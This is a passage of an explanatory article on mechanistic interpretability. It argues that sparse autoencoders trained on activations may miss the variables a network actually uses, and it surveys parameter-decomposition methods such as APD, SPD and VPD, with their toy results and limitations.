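These limits make it harder to check a model for dangerous computation. Lindsey and colleagues think their graphs could sometimes catch a problem but would very probably miss important ones. If their method found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

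## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders learn from activations, and even a transcoder sees only what enters and leaves a layer. In a 2025 post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that activations are the wrong place to start. They distinguished two kinds of feature:

- **Features of the activations** capture the statistical structure of a layer's activations. One way to look for them is to seek the shortest description of the activations in bits.
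- **Features of the model** are the variables that the network's own computation uses. One way to look for them is to draw the whole computation as a graph with features as nodes, and choose the features that give the simplest graph.

A sparse autoencoder searches for features of the activations, and the post gives four reasons why these may not be features of the model.

### How activations can mislead

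Activations reflect patterns in the data, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the network outputs their sum. If *y* happens to equal *x*² in every text, the activations lie on a parabola, and a dictionary will learn atoms for segments of it, even though the network uses only the direction (1, 1). This is why Gurnee and colleagues couldn't rely on plotting the curve alone and also had to change the character count and observe the output.

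Second, the network may divide a curve differently from the dictionary. In Apollo Research's example, an autoencoder covers a curve with 500 atoms, while later layers use 100 directions, widely spaced along most of the curve and closely spaced in a few important places. If the curve represents age, a network might need to distinguish 17 from 18 but not 43 from 44. Measuring how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations would not detect this mismatch.

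The third problem is the one Smith illustrated with coloured shapes, where the autoencoder learns "red square" instead of "red" plus "square". In the comments on the post, a co-author added that the reverse can also happen. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, separate atoms need six active entries and combined atoms need nine, so the autoencoder learns the separate ones, even though the network might use the combinations.

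The fourth problem is that computing something leaves by-products. Suppose two neurons approximate *x*² between 0 and 2 by computing ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* − 1), and the next layer adds the first to twice the second:

| *x* | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 4 |

The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2). But an autoencoder can rebuild every activation from atoms along (1, 0) and (1, 1), and nothing in the activations favours (1, 2). In this example, the output weights show the right direction. Finding it would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions in superposition, using ten neurons for each function. The atoms might still look meaningful there, because each would lie close to the neurons' pattern for some particular task.

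### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on this at Apollo Research, gave an example in which no dictionary works, even though a linear probe can read every feature from a single direction. In his example, a language model has directions for 1,000 animals, all within a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty attribute directions, such as "size" and "furriness", span the same subspace, so each animal is a weighted sum of attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about cats, while others read the attribute directions, for example to link furry animals with allergies.

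If the "cat" direction has length one and draws equally on fifty perpendicular attributes, each has a weight of about 0.14. A text about a cat then reads 1 along "cat" and 0.14 along "size". Someone who draws the model's circuits has to choose which atoms to use as nodes:

| The circuit reads | Atoms are animals | Atoms are attributes | Both, at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 large connection | 50 connections of 0.02 | 1 large and 50 small |
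| "size" | 1,000 small connections | 1 large connection | 1 large and 1,000 small |

Listing all 1,050 directions doesn't help, as the last column shows. The animal vectors alone add up to the activation, and so do the attribute vectors, so using both at full strength gives twice the activation. If the dictionary halves every strength, the strengths no longer match the values that the circuits read.

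All 1,050 features are what Garg and colleagues call linearly accessible, but the activation is not the sum of all of them. So every feature could be a direction even if no single dictionary clearly explained the circuits.

Some commenters replied that the attributes are the real units, because an elephant in this model is only a bundle of attributes. Bushnaq answered that the model can still have circuits that respond to that exact bundle, and that a graph made of attributes would hide them. Combinations of neurons can also express every feature, but few people think neurons are the right units. Bushnaq expected the problem to remain if each animal also had its own random label, though he wanted to check this. The example is a thought experiment, and his view that such cases are common is a guess.

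### Several levels of description

The replies to the Apollo Research post mostly accepted its examples but disputed its conclusion. One commenter argued that descriptions at several levels can be useful. If an autoencoder finds a single "red square" atom where the network uses separate features for "red" and "square", it is still valuable to learn that the network represents both concepts. Researchers can also trace what later layers do with each atom, add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to get the effect of "red", and discard atoms that have no effect on the output. Another commenter found the post's problems plausible but thought a single layer's activations were still a very good place to start.

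Supporters of the post replied that the same defence would work for neurons, which describe the activations with no error. They argued that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right combinations of neurons, and that if this requires information about later layers, activations alone are not enough.

Dictionary atoms can be good leads even when they don't match the network's variables, and the examples don't show how often the mismatch occurs. But a full explanation has to use the network's own variables, so a method that aims to provide one needs more than a single layer's activations.

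### Parts that add up to the weights

One source of that information is the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of parts. They set three aims:

- **Faithfulness:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
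- **Simplicity:** each part involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means few layers and matrices of low rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction.

In the triangle example, the matrix that writes the three features has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It is the sum of three rank-one matrices, each with one of these columns and zeros elsewhere. A text where "French" is the only active feature needs only the first of them.

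Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the weights matters for an input. It then runs the network with only the most important parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. On toy networks, one storing 5 features in 2 dimensions and another storing 40 in 10, it found one part per feature. The parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity above 0.99) but were 7–11% too short. It also worked on a network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, although some parts covered two functions.

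APD doesn't scale because every part is as large as the whole network. It also worked only in a narrow range of settings, and its gradient estimates can be poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large parts with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which researchers can group afterwards. A small trained network gives each piece a score from 0 to 1, predicting how necessary it is for an input. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between its score and 1, and the output should stay the same.

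Randomly weakening the pieces is a stricter test than removing all the unnecessary ones at once. Suppose one piece adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the random test counts both as necessary. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to a two-layer transformer trained on a copying task, and to GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's. With so little text, training can add new computation to the unused pieces, so the result may not describe the original model.

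### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they split all of its weight matrices except those that embed and unembed tokens. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces.

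Requiring the parts to sum to the network's weights doesn't by itself stop a method from adding ever more narrow parts, though Braun and colleagues had argued that it would. A decomposition could give every training text its own part, then add one final part that makes the sum correct and never counts as necessary. This would be a lookup table that doesn't explain the network. The adversarial test rules it out, because no combination of the unnecessary parts may change the output.

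The same condition lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains one text and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work on both. Attribution graphs for single prompts aren't guaranteed to combine this way.

Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 necessary per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model itself was equally good:

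| Pieces | Loss | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with necessity above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with necessity above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The most encouraging result is that VPD showed less sign of splitting than transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the atoms they were given. VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives.

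A single piece can also span more than one attention head. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces had little effect on it.

The decomposition is much less convincing against a persistent adversary. The divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, when the two had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny interference from thousands of idle pieces, but they don't know how much is enough. The amount required can determine whether an explanation passes. When the model had to close an angle bracket, a graph of 14 pieces gave the right answer with everything else removed, but failed completely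 when the adversary could partly restore the rest.

They also edited the model by hand, changing what a single piece writes so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and they admit that they picked a favourable task. Their graphs also don't explain the whole computation, because the graphs track how strongly pieces influence each other but not what the neurons do with them.

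### Back towards activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies weight decomposition to the largest model so far, but with a compromise. It ties each rank-one piece to one feature of the activations, so that the piece is on exactly when the feature is active. The active pieces have to reproduce the output of the matrix being studied, which avoids sending a training signal through the later layers. The paper tests one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which is Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters.

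On Gemma 2 2B, a judge who saw four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't found the odd one out 62% of the time. For VPD, the judge succeeded 20% of the time, which is chance. A rival ran this test on a single matrix, whereas VPD was designed for whole models, but the result suggests that VPD won't scale without changes.

Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the pieces sum to the weights and can be removed separately, after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. Those requirements distinguished parameter decomposition from dictionaries, and under the looser definition a transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition. The method therefore inherits some of the problems that Apollo Research described, such as atoms that follow the data. Shi and colleagues say the scalability and interpretation of parameter decomposition are still being evaluated.

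### Replacing linear features or explaining them

If weight decomposition succeeded, it would probably explain linear features more than replace them. Braun and colleagues regard the parts as steps in the network's algorithm, and suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A rank-one part reads from one direction and writes to another, so the parts determine the directions. In the toy network with five features, the parts gave the same five directions that the 2022 study found. In Bushnaq's example, some parts would read "cat" and others "size", so one dictionary would not have to fit both.

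The parts found by decomposing the weights might also explain how features are arranged. Braun and colleagues conjecture that an autoencoder's Einstein atom points partly in the "physics" direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies in that direction. Tacit knowledge, such as a rule for how a knight moves, could appear as a part even though no activation represents it.

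Parameter decomposition could also test the strong hypothesis, because a mechanism that rotates a circle has to read a plane. Current methods build everything from rank-one pieces, each of which reads a single direction by construction, so the evidence would have to come from how the pieces group together. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a method for grouping them but didn't tune it carefully, and they rarely used it because most pieces made sense individually.
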